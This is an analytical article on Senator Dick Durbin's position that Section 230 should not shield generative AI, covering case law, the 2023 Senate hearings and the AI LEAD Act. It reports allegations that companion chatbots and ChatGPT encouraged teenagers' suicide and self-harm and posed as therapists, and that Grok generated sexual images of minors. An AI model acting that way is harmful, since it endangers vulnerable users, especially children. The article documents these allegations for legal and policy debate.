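# Dick Durbin on Section 230 and whether it should shield generative AI

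## What Section 230 protects, and whether it covers what an AI system writes

Section 230, which the US Congress passed in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, protects online services from most lawsuits over what other people post on them. For example, the victim of a defamatory Facebook post can sue the post's author but usually not Facebook. Chatbots such as ChatGPT raise the question of whether the law also protects a company when its own AI system writes the harmful words, which Congress had no reason to consider in 1996.

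Dick Durbin, a Democrat who has represented Illinois in the Senate since 1997, thinks Section 230 should not shield generative AI. He has been the Democratic whip, the party's second-ranking senator, since 2005. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee from 2021 until January 2025 and has since been its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. He did not run for re-election in 2026, and his term ends on January 3, 2027. He argues that the 1996 protection was a mistake and that people harmed by AI systems should be able to sue the companies that make them. How much that would change depends on whether Section 230 already covers AI output. If it does, Congress would have to remove that protection, but otherwise it would only have to avoid creating one.

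### Who gets the protection, and for what

The core of Section 230 is a single sentence, subsection (c)(1). It bars courts from treating the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". Judges usually split this into three conditions: the defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. *Jane Doe v. Facebook, Inc* (2026), a November decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sets out these conditions in their standard form.

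Most online companies meet the first condition easily. *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a briefing by Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, gives Facebook, Google and Amazon as examples. A chatbot that runs on a company's servers and answers many users fits the definition too.

For the second condition, courts consider the duty a claim rests on rather than the claim's name. A negligence suit over a post that a service failed to remove treats the service as a publisher, just as a libel suit does, because the service could meet that duty only by monitoring and removing what users write.

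The third condition depends on the word "another". An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, includes a case in which a court applied this definition to a data broker's consumer dossiers. Because the definition includes the words "in part", two parties can both be providers of the same item, and a service that helped to create it cannot claim protection by pointing to the other provider.

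In 1995 a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Rulings like that gave services a reason not to moderate at all, as the Ninth Circuit recounts in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Congress wanted Section 230 to remove that reason.

Courts soon extended the protection beyond that problem. In *Zeran v. AOL* (1997), an anonymous user had posted advertisements with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received death threats and complained to AOL. He sued because AOL was slow to remove the posts and let new ones appear. He argued that AOL was liable under traditional libel law, which holds a distributor such as a bookseller liable once it knows that what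 it carries is defamatory. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a distributor is one kind of publisher and that Section 230 therefore protected AOL even after Zeran's warning. Other courts followed, and services have since generally kept their protection even when they know about a harmful post and leave it up.

What costs a service its protection is a hand in the content. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to what makes the content unlawful, and the Congressional Research Service illustrates the line with three cases:

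- Roommates.com kept its protection for an open text box in which users described the roommate they wanted. It lost it for search and email systems that it had designed to filter listings by sex, sexual orientation and the presence of children.
- Google kept its protection when a search result, by running snippets together, wrongly suggested that a man had been in a case about indecency with a child. Removing spaces and changing fonts did not create the defamatory meaning.
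- Accusearch, a website that sold confidential telephone records, lost its protection although other people had obtained the records, because it had paid them to do so.

Under subsection (e), Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law, communications privacy law or, since 2018, certain civil claims and state prosecutions over sex trafficking. States can enforce their other laws only if those laws are consistent with Section 230.

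The list has no general exception for federal civil claims. If Congress creates a new right to sue AI companies without mentioning Section 230, a company can try to use Section 230 as a defense, and the Congressional Research Service warned that courts might read the new law as limited by it. The plaintiff in *Jane Doe v. Facebook* ran into this problem when she sued Meta under an existing federal law that lets trafficking victims sue anyone who knowingly benefits from the trafficking. The Ninth Circuit threw out that claim because it was based on Meta's alleged failure to keep traffickers off Instagram. The 2018 exception allows such claims only where the underlying conduct also amounts to the federal crime of sex trafficking.

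### A chatbot that invents an accusation

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about a local accountant, and it answers that the accountant went to prison for fraud, which nobody has ever written before. The accountant sues the chatbot's maker for defamation. The maker runs an interactive computer service, and a defamation claim treats it as a publisher, so the case depends on the third condition, whether the accusation came from somebody else.

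The two men who wrote Section 230 think it does not cover what a chatbot writes. Ron Wyden, now a Democratic senator from Oregon, and Chris Cox, a former Republican congressman from California, both opposed extending the shield to chatbots in 2023, according to Brown Political Review's *Section 230 Is Not Fit for AI*. Cox also agreed with the journalist Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in *Does Section 230 Protect AI*, that the law would not protect a chatbot's maker. Their view has some historical value, but courts interpret the text Congress enacted, not its sponsors' later opinions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also told senators in 2023 that Section 230 does not apply.

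Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, argued for the same result from the statute's text. A language model drafts sentences in response to a request, so courts will probably find that it "develops" content. A company that is even partly responsible for developing content is an information content provider. On this reading, the company in the accountant's case is a provider because its system produced the false statement, which is the unlawful part.

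The lawyer Jess Miers argued the opposite in March 2023. In a passage quoted by the Congressional Research Service, she wrote that ChatGPT "is entirely driven by third-party input" because users supply the prompts, other people wrote the training text, and the software predicts which words should follow. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has taken the same position. The best legal support for this reading comes from older cases on search engines. Two federal trial courts held that Section 230 covers autocomplete suggestions, even when a suggestion pairs a person's name with something unsavoury.

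The two readings give much the same result when a chatbot repeats a newspaper's false accusation word for word. The newspaper created the falsehood and the chatbot passed it on, much as a search engine does. Because the chatbot added nothing to what made the words unlawful, it should usually be protected under the material contribution test, though Perault's side could answer that the model generated the words afresh and presented them as its own.

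The invented conviction separates them, and it is a real problem for Miers's reading. The autocomplete rulings rested on the idea that a suggestion shows only that other users and websites had already connected the name with the term. But the user typed only the accountant's name, and nothing in the training data connected it with fraud, so the accountant has no third party to sue. The Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* answers the argument that a chatbot merely "remixes" existing text with the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's point that all human speech rearranges words the speaker has met before. If remixing text didn't count as creating it, no author would be an information content provider.

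Harder cases lie between the two. One plaintiff alleged that Microsoft's Bing had merged facts about him with facts about a man of similar name who had pleaded guilty to seditious conspiracy. Each fact came from a human source, but the combination was false. *Accusearch* offers some support for holding Microsoft responsible for the combination, while the Google snippet case weighs against it. Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley place AI products on a spectrum, with retrieval at the protected end and creation at the other. That seems right, and it means Section 230 can protect a product for one answer but not for another.

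### What the courts have decided by late 2026

No appeals court appears to have ruled on whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's answer. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that chatbots would not be protected during the 2023 Supreme Court argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about video recommendations, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won’t be a savior for generative AI*. The Court resolved the case without interpreting Section 230. In January 2026, Swift (2026), in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI*, still described the choice between "creator" and host as undecided.

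The closest ruling came two months later, in a case about advertising. The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* had lost money in a stock scam they found through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which takes an advertiser's message and generates text and images around it. Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal trial court in Northern California refused to apply Section 230. He wrote that the scammers had inspired the language, but it was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he ruled that Section 230 barred the claims in *Suddeth v. Meta*, a case about the same sort of scam in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements.

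Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads *Bouck* as distinguishing new output, which Section 230 would not cover, from verbatim copying, which it would. That is close to the result in the accountant's case. But *Bouck* is weak authority because it is one trial judge's ruling on unproven allegations. In June, Seeborg dismissed the suit anyway because, if Meta had made the false statements, the case was really about securities fraud, and federal law blocks that kind of suit under state law.

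A service does not lose the protection just because it uses AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which the same trial court found that X kept its protection when it used generative AI to moderate posts.

AI companies themselves have mostly fought on other ground:

- OpenAI faces a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. It argues that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also invoked the First Amendment, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.
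- Google tried to end a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, whom its Bard chatbot had allegedly accused of sexual assault. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the suit continue, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she decided this stage on ordinary defamation precedents.
- Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, had used several defences in a lawsuit over its product by October 2025, but not Section 230. A commentator told Fortune (2025) that this was "kind of a recognition" that the defence probably fails for chatbots.

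The last inference is plausible but goes a little far. A company may leave out a defence because it expects to lose, wants to avoid setting a bad precedent, or has a better argument for that case. Another company could still raise Section 230 later. The suits over sexual images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may test that defence. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes a suit by three Tennessee teenagers who say that Grok turned their photographs into child sexual abuse material.

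Whichever case it is, an appellate answer may now take longer. *California v. Meta*, decided on August 10, 2026, arose from thousands of lawsuits that accuse social media companies of designing products that harm children. The trial judge had allowed many of the claims to proceed despite Section 230, and Meta appealed immediately. A defendant normally has to wait for a final judgment before appealing, but Meta relied on an exception for rulings that a later appeal could not repair. That exception covers, for example, officials who have a right not to stand trial.

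The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from suit, so a company that loses on it can appeal after trial. Meta pointed to the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought". The judges read them as part of a clause that overrides inconsistent state laws, and observed that Congress grants immunity from suit explicitly when it wants to. The Tenth Circuit, the only other appeals court to have faced the issue directly, had reached the same conclusion in 2016.

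The Ninth Circuit's ruling removes a company's automatic right to an immediate appeal when a trial judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that Section 230 is valuable mainly because it ends bad cases early. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, adds that small services cannot pay for long litigation as Meta can, and will take down users' speech to avoid it. The harm is real but affects a narrower group than these critics suggest, because trial judges can still dismiss a case at the outset, as Seeborg did in *Suddeth*. If the judge refuses, an AI company could have to disclose internal documents and go through a trial before any appeals court considers whether its chatbot's words were its own.

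### Why claims about design can get through

A plaintiff can sometimes avoid the argument over who wrote the words by suing over the product's design. The leading case is *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Snapchat had a filter that displayed a user's speed on a photo or video, and many young users believed the app would reward them for passing 100 miles an hour. Three young men died in a high-speed crash after one of them opened the filter. The parents of two of them sued Snap for negligent design, and the Ninth Circuit let the suit proceed. Snap could have met its duty to make a reasonably safe product without monitoring or removing anything a user posted, so the claim did not depend on treating Snap as a publisher.

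A plaintiff cannot avoid Section 230 just by calling something a design defect, as *Jane Doe v. Facebook* shows. The plaintiff argued that Instagram should have verified ages and identities, but the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 barred this theory because such checks were tied to Meta's role as a publisher of users' content. Her claim that Instagram lacked an adequate tool for reporting trafficking survived, since Meta could improve the tool without necessarily monitoring posts. Her claim that Meta should have warned users about traffickers failed. The decision is not binding precedent, but it is a fair example of how finely judges now distinguish between the claims in a complaint.

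Plaintiffs have gotten further in other courts. Massachusetts' highest court let the state's design claims against Meta proceed in April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta From Claims* (2026). In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable over allegedly addictive features that harmed a child's mental health.

Design claims probably fit chatbots better than social media. The age-check theory failed against Instagram because the danger came from other users, whom Meta would have had to screen. A teenager alone with a companion chatbot isn't exposed to other users. If a family claims that the maker built the system to encourage dependence, or to keep talking when a child mentions suicide, the duty concerns how the company built and tested its own product. Even a court that accepted Miers's account of where the words come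 from could let that claim proceed, though the family would still have to prove that the design was defective and caused the harm.

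## The 2023 hearings: what Durbin thinks Congress should learn from Section 230

Durbin bases his case against applying Section 230 to AI on what he thinks the law did to social media, and has said little about what its words mean. He made much of this case in 2023 at hearings of the Senate Judiciary Committee, which he then chaired.

Durbin was already blaming Section 230 for harm to children before he connected it with AI. On March 8, 2023, at a hearing on *Gonzalez v. Google*, he described mothers who had recently come to the committee with photographs of their dead children. One of them, Kristin Bride, lost her son to suicide after bullies targeted him on an anonymous messaging app. Durbin said Section 230 prevented the mothers from holding the platforms accountable. The head of the Drug Enforcement Administration had also told him that platforms did very little to stop dealers from selling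 counterfeit drugs to children. The transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Platform Accountability* (2023), records the same explanation for this inaction: "Why? Section 230." He wanted platforms to have an incentive to protect children, and to face civil suits if they failed.

### The exchange with Sam Altman

The committee's technology subcommittee held the first of a planned series of AI hearings on May 16, 2023. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, IBM's chief privacy officer Christina Montgomery, and Gary Marcus, a retired New York University psychologist and critic of current AI systems. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, opened by calling Section 230 a mistake that Congress should not repeat. Durbin took up the point in his questioning.

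According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Durbin told Altman that Congress had absolved online platforms of liability "for a period of time" as the industry came into being. He then reminded Altman of a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher in which, by Durbin's account, Altman had agreed that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI and that developers should not have full immunity for harms their products cause. Durbin asked what the country had learned from Section 230 that applied to AI.

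Altman said he didn't yet know the right answer. He thought a very new technology needed a new framework, with responsibility divided among companies like his, the people who build on their tools, and users. Durbin said the government had given online platforms breathing space and that he wasn't sure he was happy with the outcome. Altman said he wasn't either. After listing child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales, Durbin said he didn't want to "repeat that mistake again."

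Durbin endorsed liability for AI companies and based a question to Altman on Altman's own reading of the statute, but he offered no legal analysis himself. He also attributed two different views to Altman, one about what the law covers and one about what protection developers should have. The show notes for the interview, On with Kara Swisher's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4 & the A.I. Arms Race* (2023), mention only the second.

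Altman did not correct him. Later in the hearing, Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether OpenAI claimed the protection, and Altman replied that he didn't think Section 230 was "even the right framework". When Graham asked whether a person harmed by the product could sue, Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise. His answers have some political weight, but they don't bind other AI companies and probably wouldn't stop OpenAI from raising the defense in court.

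Durbin considered agency oversight as well as lawsuits. He asked Marcus which federal agency could handle AI and said he hoped Congress would create a good one, though he worried that it would have no power over foreign developers.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wanted to rely much more on the courts. He expected the industry to capture any new agency, and asked the witnesses, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He proposed a federal right to sue, including through class actions, for anyone harmed by generative AI, for example by medical or election misinformation. Altman asked whether people couldn't already sue. Hawley agreed that Section 230 did not protect OpenAI, but said that no federal law guaranteed that an injured person could sue.

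Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade and that existing law has no good way to deal with mass-produced misinformation. He also questioned an assumption several people in the room had been making, saying "we don't even know that 230 does or does not apply here". Hawley said Congress could easily settle that question.

It turned out to be harder than he suggested. After the May 2023 hearing, Axios reported an apparent consensus that Section 230 should not apply to AI, but warned that Altman would never agree to total liability. In June, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it by unanimous consent that December, according to *Hawley Calls Out Big Tech Greed*, published by Hawley's office. Critics outside Congress included Bailey (2023), who argued in *A.I. Needs Section 230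 To Flourish* that the bill would stifle the technology.

Durbin followed up in writing, asking Altman which features mattered most in a liability framework. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) replied that AI services, companies that build on them and users should share responsibility, each for the choices it controls. He wrote that overly strict rules would lead companies to restrict what their systems can do, which would harm free speech and education, but that under lax rules a company could profit while society bore the damage. He suggested looking at what each party deliberately did, such as whether the developer had stated which uses it forbade or had built reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored the rules or worked around the safeguards.

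Shared responsibility is a sensible principle, and courts already divide fault among several parties in many injury cases. But the details of Altman's proposal suit OpenAI. A company can easily forbid a use in its terms of service, and under his wording that could count in its favor even if its safeguards were poor. The proposal also fits deliberate misuse better than other harms. When a chatbot invents a criminal conviction in reply to an innocent question, the user hasn't done anything wrong, and there may be no other company involved.

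### Voice cloning and lawful speech

At a hearing on AI and human rights on June 13, 2023, Durbin was more specific about what an AI company should answer for. Crowell & Moring's *US Senate Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* recounts that one witness, an Arizona mother named Jennifer DeStefano, had been targeted by a scammer who used an imitation of her daughter's voice to fake a kidnapping.

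Durbin questioned another witness, Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights nonprofit. Her organization opposed his STOP CSAM Act, a bill to let victims of online child sexual exploitation sue platforms. In an interview about liability for generative AI, she had said that people using these tools are engaged in "expressive conduct". That phrase worried Durbin. He said that a company that releases voice-cloning software should foresee some of the ways people will abuse it, and should be legally liable for the harm if its safeguards are inadequate.

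This is close to ordinary negligence law, under which defendants are usually liable if they could have foreseen the harm and didn't take reasonable care to prevent it. A company would be liable for a scam committed with its product if it had skipped precautions that a careful company would have taken. IBM had told the May hearing that it also favored making liability depend on reasonable care.

Reeve Givens replied that companies have a profit motive and act when they are "scared of liability". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witness During Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, a press release issued under Durbin's chairmanship, mostly paraphrases her, but the argument behind her answer is serious. A platform may face an expensive lawsuit if it leaves up a harmful post, but it usually loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful one. If the law makes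 platforms liable for what users say, they will delete whatever looks risky, including much that is legal. The people whose lawful posts are deleted have done nothing wrong, and they are not in court to object. That is why she worried about the "heavy thumb" of regulation and wanted market pressure to push companies toward safety.

The argument also applies to voice cloning. Film studios can use it for dubbing, people losing their voices can use it to keep speaking, and satirists can use it to mock politicians. A company afraid of lawsuits might refuse to allow any of these uses.

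Durbin replied that he disagreed with Reeve Givens's premise that the market was more important than the victims. He called accountability for what people produce "as basic as justice in America", and said that keeping "Section 230 or something like it" at the expense of stopping child exploitation went too far. That is a fair reply to someone defending profits, but Reeve Givens then said she was worried about other users who post lawful content. Durbin ended by saying there had to be a line that protects the marketplace without exploiting innocent people, but he did not say where it should go.

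Her objection is stronger against the STOP CSAM Act than against his voice-cloning example. A social network has to judge an enormous number of other people's posts. A voice-cloning company could ask for proof that the voice's owner agreed, without judging what anyone wants to say with it. That check would have made the fake kidnapping harder to carry out. It would also block some lawful speech, including the satirist's, but probably much less than a social network would by deleting every post that might lead to a lawsuit.

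### Does the history support the lesson?

Durbin never set out his argument from social media step by step. Taken together, his remarks come to roughly this:

1. Congress passed Section 230 to give a young industry breathing space.
2. Platforms then had too little reason to prevent harm, and serious harm followed.
3. AI is now at the stage that online platforms had reached in 1996.
4. If AI companies face liability from the start, the same thing won't happen again.

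Congress did pass Section 230 partly to give the young internet industry room to grow, but it also wanted to undo the penalty on moderation that the Prodigy ruling had created. Blumenthal mentioned both aims in March 2023, when he described Section 230 as protection for a startup industry "if it tried to weed out the bad stuff".

Durbin's phrase "for a period of time" misdescribes the law, because the 1996 act set no expiry date for the protection. He was more accurate on January 31, 2024, when the chief executives of Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and Discord testified about child exploitation. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Big Tech and the Online Child Sexual Exploitation Crisis* (2025), he said the industry alone was not to blame and that "those of us in Congress need to look in the mirror". He said Section 230 had immunized "fledgling" platforms and then stayed largely unchanged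 for about 30 years while they became hugely profitable. Graham called for repeal that day, while Durbin asked Congress to pass the five child-safety bills that the committee had approved unanimously, including his own.

But if the mistake was to leave a startup protection in place for three decades, Congress could avoid it by giving AI companies a shield that expires after, say, five years. Hawley told the March 2023 hearing that courts had almost completely rewritten Section 230. If so, Congress might need to draft an AI shield more tightly. Durbin's account of the history is compatible with giving AI companies no shield, but it doesn't rule out one that expires or is more tightly drafted.

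Nobody at these hearings disputed that children had been seriously harmed online, but it is much less clear how much of that harm Section 230 caused. Durbin reported in January 2024 that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received about 1,380 tips a day in 2013 and 100,000 a day in 2023. Section 230 was in force throughout, so it can't explain the rise by itself, and tips also increase when companies look harder. Durbin himself attributed the growth solely to changes in technology. In a written question to Altman, he cited a jump of almost 60 percent in children's daily time on social media between 2015 and 2021, alongside worsening mental health among teenagers, but those figures show only that the two happened together. Section 230 also never blocked federal criminal prosecutions, including for drug sales.

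His claim about incentives is more convincing. He observed that several companies introduced child-safety improvements in the week before their chief executives had to testify. That suggests they could have acted earlier and were responding to pressure, which a credible threat of lawsuits would also create.

AI differs from the internet of 1996 in ways that mostly support Durbin's argument. Early platforms carried more of other people's words than they could check, whereas an AI company builds and tests the system that produces the words. Marcus made a similar point in May 2023 when he distinguished reproducing content from generating it. Google and Microsoft, which were already selling AI products, were also well established. The case for breathing space is stronger for startups and developers who release their models openly. Altman warned the senators about regulation that OpenAI could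 handle but a smaller company couldn't, and the cost of defending lawsuits raises the same problem.

Liability would probably reduce harm, but it would not prevent it reliably.

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* (2024) opposes blanket immunity but finds many obstacles to holding a model's maker liable for defamation, speech that is part of a crime, or wrongful death. In a case like DeStefano's, the victim would have to show that the toolmaker should be liable for a crime that somebody else chose to commit. The scammer may be impossible to find, and the victim may not even know which company's tool the scammer used.

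It is also unclear which shield Durbin was warning against. If Altman's reading is right and Section 230 never covered what an AI system writes, AI companies had no special protection in 2023, and people could already sue them under ordinary state law. The mistake could then be repeated only if Congress passed a new immunity or courts extended Section 230 to AI output. Courts could still do so, since *Generative AI and Section 230* (2026), a briefing from the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, still calls the subject a grey area. A short law like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed would prevent that extension.

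Justifying a new right to sue also requires arguing that existing law leaves too many injured people without a remedy. Marcus came closer than Durbin to arguing this in May 2023, when he told Hawley that laws written long before AI do not give enough coverage.

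## The AI LEAD Act: letting people sue over AI as a defective product

On September 16, 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that chatbots had harmed their children. Hawley chaired the hearing, and Durbin was the subcommittee's senior Democrat. All three parents had already sued, and no court had yet decided whether their accounts were true. They made these allegations, according to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025):

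- Megan Garcia of Florida said that Character.AI's chatbots drew her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into sexual role play and claimed to be licensed psychotherapists. He died by suicide. She said the app had no way to get him help when he confided suicidal thoughts.
- Matthew Raine of California said that ChatGPT went from helping his 16-year-old son, Adam, with homework to encouraging his suicidal thoughts. Adam died by suicide in April 2025. By Raine's count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did.
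- A Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe (not the plaintiff in the Facebook case) said that her son, who has autism, began to harm himself after Character.AI's chatbots encouraged it and turned him against his parents. He was living in a residential treatment center.

Durbin compared the fight ahead with his campaign against the tobacco companies. He said 25 percent of grade-school children used tobacco when he started, and fewer than 5 percent do now. He then previewed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court. He said giving victims "a day in court" was the quickest way to solve the problem, and that he knew from his time as a trial lawyer that it got companies' attention.

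The history of tobacco shows that Congress can take on a powerful industry, but the lawsuits were slow. Smokers began suing in the 1950s and mostly lost for decades, and the states didn't win their big settlement until 1998. Taxes, age limits and smoking bans also helped, and the one measure Durbin named, the ban on smoking on airplanes, was a regulation. He made a better argument later in the hearing: "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change."

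These families had already sued under state law, but two reasons for adding a federal right to sue came up at the hearing. Blumenthal said AI companies defend themselves by calling a chatbot a service, not a product, which would put it outside product liability law. Doe said Character.AI had used its terms of service to force her family into private arbitration.

### What an injured person would have to prove

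Durbin introduced the bill, S. 2937, on September 29, 2025, with Hawley as co-sponsor. It would settle the argument Blumenthal described by making every AI system a "covered product". The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) defines AI systems to include software that makes or helps to make predictions, recommendations or decisions by almost any computational method. That includes chatbots, but also credit scoring, hiring software and the algorithms that choose what people see on Instagram.

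A developer would be liable if the injured person showed that, more likely than not, one of four things caused the harm:

- The developer did not take reasonable care in designing the system.
- The developer did not take reasonable care to provide adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express warranty, meaning a definite promise or statement about it. A claim that an app is safe for 12-year-olds might count.
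- The system had a defect that made it unreasonably dangerous when someone used it, or misused it in a foreseeable way. Here the developer is liable even if it "exercised all possible care", which lawyers call strict liability.

To win a claim of careless design, the claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the system wasn't reasonably safe without it. In a case like Garcia's, the alternative might be a chatbot that stops the role play and gives a crisis line when a child mentions suicide. The accountant with the invented fraud conviction would find this harder to show, because developers haven't been able to stop language models from inventing facts. The accountant could propose a more modest change, such as making the chatbot check a source before it accuses a named person of a crime.

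A claimant would not have to show a reasonable alternative design if the existing design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could also infer a defect from the incident itself if it was the kind that defects ordinarily cause and nothing else fully explained it. This would help claimants, since outsiders can rarely tell which part of a model's training produced a particular reply.

The bill is less clear about strict liability. It applies the alternative-design test to claims of careless design, but words the test using the strict liability term "unreasonably dangerous". In ordinary product law, strict liability best fits manufacturing defects, such as the one bottle in a million with a cracked neck. Software has no close equivalent, because users generally get the same model. Courts would therefore have to decide whether someone can challenge a chatbot's design under strict liability without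 proposing a better one. If so, AI developers would face a tougher rule than other manufacturers do in the many states that require an alternative design.

In a failure-to-warn claim, the claimant would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn about risks that are open and obvious to the user, but the bill presumes that a risk is not obvious to anyone under 18. If a company argued that everybody knows a chatbot is only a machine, it would have to overcome that presumption when the user was 14.

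"Harm" covers physical injury, property damage, lost money, damage to reputation, emotional distress and certain offensive distortions of a person's behavior. This is a substantial extension of ordinary product liability law, which rarely compensates people for lost money or distress alone.

### Who could be sued, and what companies could no longer put in their terms

A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, such as a clinic with a chatbot on its website. Deployers would face the same liability as developers if they substantially modified the system, or if they intentionally misused it and caused the harm. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss them from the case once a solvent developer was a party to it.

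If the developer is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach, though, the deployer could be liable for everything the developer did wrong. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but it won't get much from a bankrupt one. This protects the injured person at the expense of a deployer that may have had no part in designing the model. The bill reduces the problem by barring foreign developers from the US market unless they appoint a US agent to receive lawsuits. That partly addresses the worry about foreign companies that Durbin raised in 2023.

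Developers who let anyone download their models would escape strict liability for harm caused solely by someone else's substantial modification, but a change counts as substantial only if the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated it. People routinely strip the safeguards from downloadable models, so a developer could hardly claim not to have anticipated that.

Injured individuals, classes of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. The bill does not list businesses, even though its headings refer to "harm to business or consumer". Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For children, the four years would not start until they turned 18.

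Doe's case shows what the rule on contracts could change. She testified that Character.AI relied on a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15, which capped the company's liability at $100. The company forced the family into arbitration, she said, and then refused to take part. The AI LEAD Act would forbid terms that waive any right, rule out any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability, and courts could not enforce them. A court would be very unlikely to find a $100 cap reasonable for a child in residential psychiatric care.

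The bill's effect on arbitration is less certain. Durbin called the use of arbitration against Doe "hideous", but his bill doesn't mention arbitration by name. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause despite a federal law against waiving consumers' rights, because Congress had not clearly overridden the general law that favors arbitration. The bill's ban on terms that rule out "any forum or procedure" is more specific than the law in that case and might be enough, but naming arbitration would remove the doubt.

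The Act would also cover harm that happened before it became law, provided the lawsuit was filed afterwards. Doe sued in 2024, so she would need a new suit to benefit. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg warns in *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* that this raises due process and fairness concerns. Those concerns seem modest for claims that a company was careless, since state law generally required reasonable care already. They are stronger for strict liability, under which a company could have to pay for an old design even if it had taken every precaution.

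### Could a company still raise Section 230?

The bill's text never mentions Section 230. Durbin didn't mention it when he introduced the bill either, judging by his statement in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. Two groups that endorsed the bill, Encode AI and Issue One, did mention Section 230. Encode's Adam Billen said that Congress had made a critical mistake by shielding social media companies, and that the Act ensures they cannot repeat social media's mistakes with AI.

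That overstates what the bill would do. A company could still raise Section 230 against a claim under the Act, as Meta did against the federal trafficking claim in *Jane Doe v. Facebook*. The claimant could reply that the later, more specific law overrides the older one. But courts are reluctant to find that Congress repealed part of a statute without saying so when both laws can operate. Both can operate here, because the AI LEAD Act could govern what a company's system creates while Section 230 continued to protect the company from liability for what other people post. So the claimant would probably have to show that Section 230 doesn't cover the claim.

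One answer, from Matt Perault, is that the output is at least partly the company's own. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took the same view before the Senate Commerce Committee in March 2026. He explained in *Testimony of Brad R. Carson* (2026) that the company selects the training data, fine-tunes the model and sets the conditions under which it runs.

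The claimant could also answer, as in *Lemmon v. Snap*, that the claim concerns design. The Act would help because its definition of design includes training, testing, the choice of data and "unexpected skills or behaviors". But classifying a chatbot as a product doesn't change what Section 230 covers.

Both answers look strong for a family like the Raines, who say that ChatGPT itself produced the harmful messages and that OpenAI rushed its safety testing. The accountant would rely mostly on the first, because the false words caused the injury.

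Both answers are much weaker when an AI system passes on what other people wrote. The bill covers recommendation algorithms, so parents could try to sue Instagram under it for steering a child toward posts about self-harm. But users wrote those posts, and courts have often protected platforms' distribution of such posts. The bill's silence would probably hurt claimants most in cases against social media companies, the ones Durbin has been criticizing longest.

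### The explicit carve-out, and the bill Carson described

Hawley and Blumenthal had already tried to address this in June 2023 with the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act (S. 1993). It would have removed Section 230 protection from any claim if the underlying conduct "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence" by the service. The bill's text, *To waive immunity under section 230 of the Communications Act of 1934* (U.S. Senate, 2023), lists only those two as sponsors.

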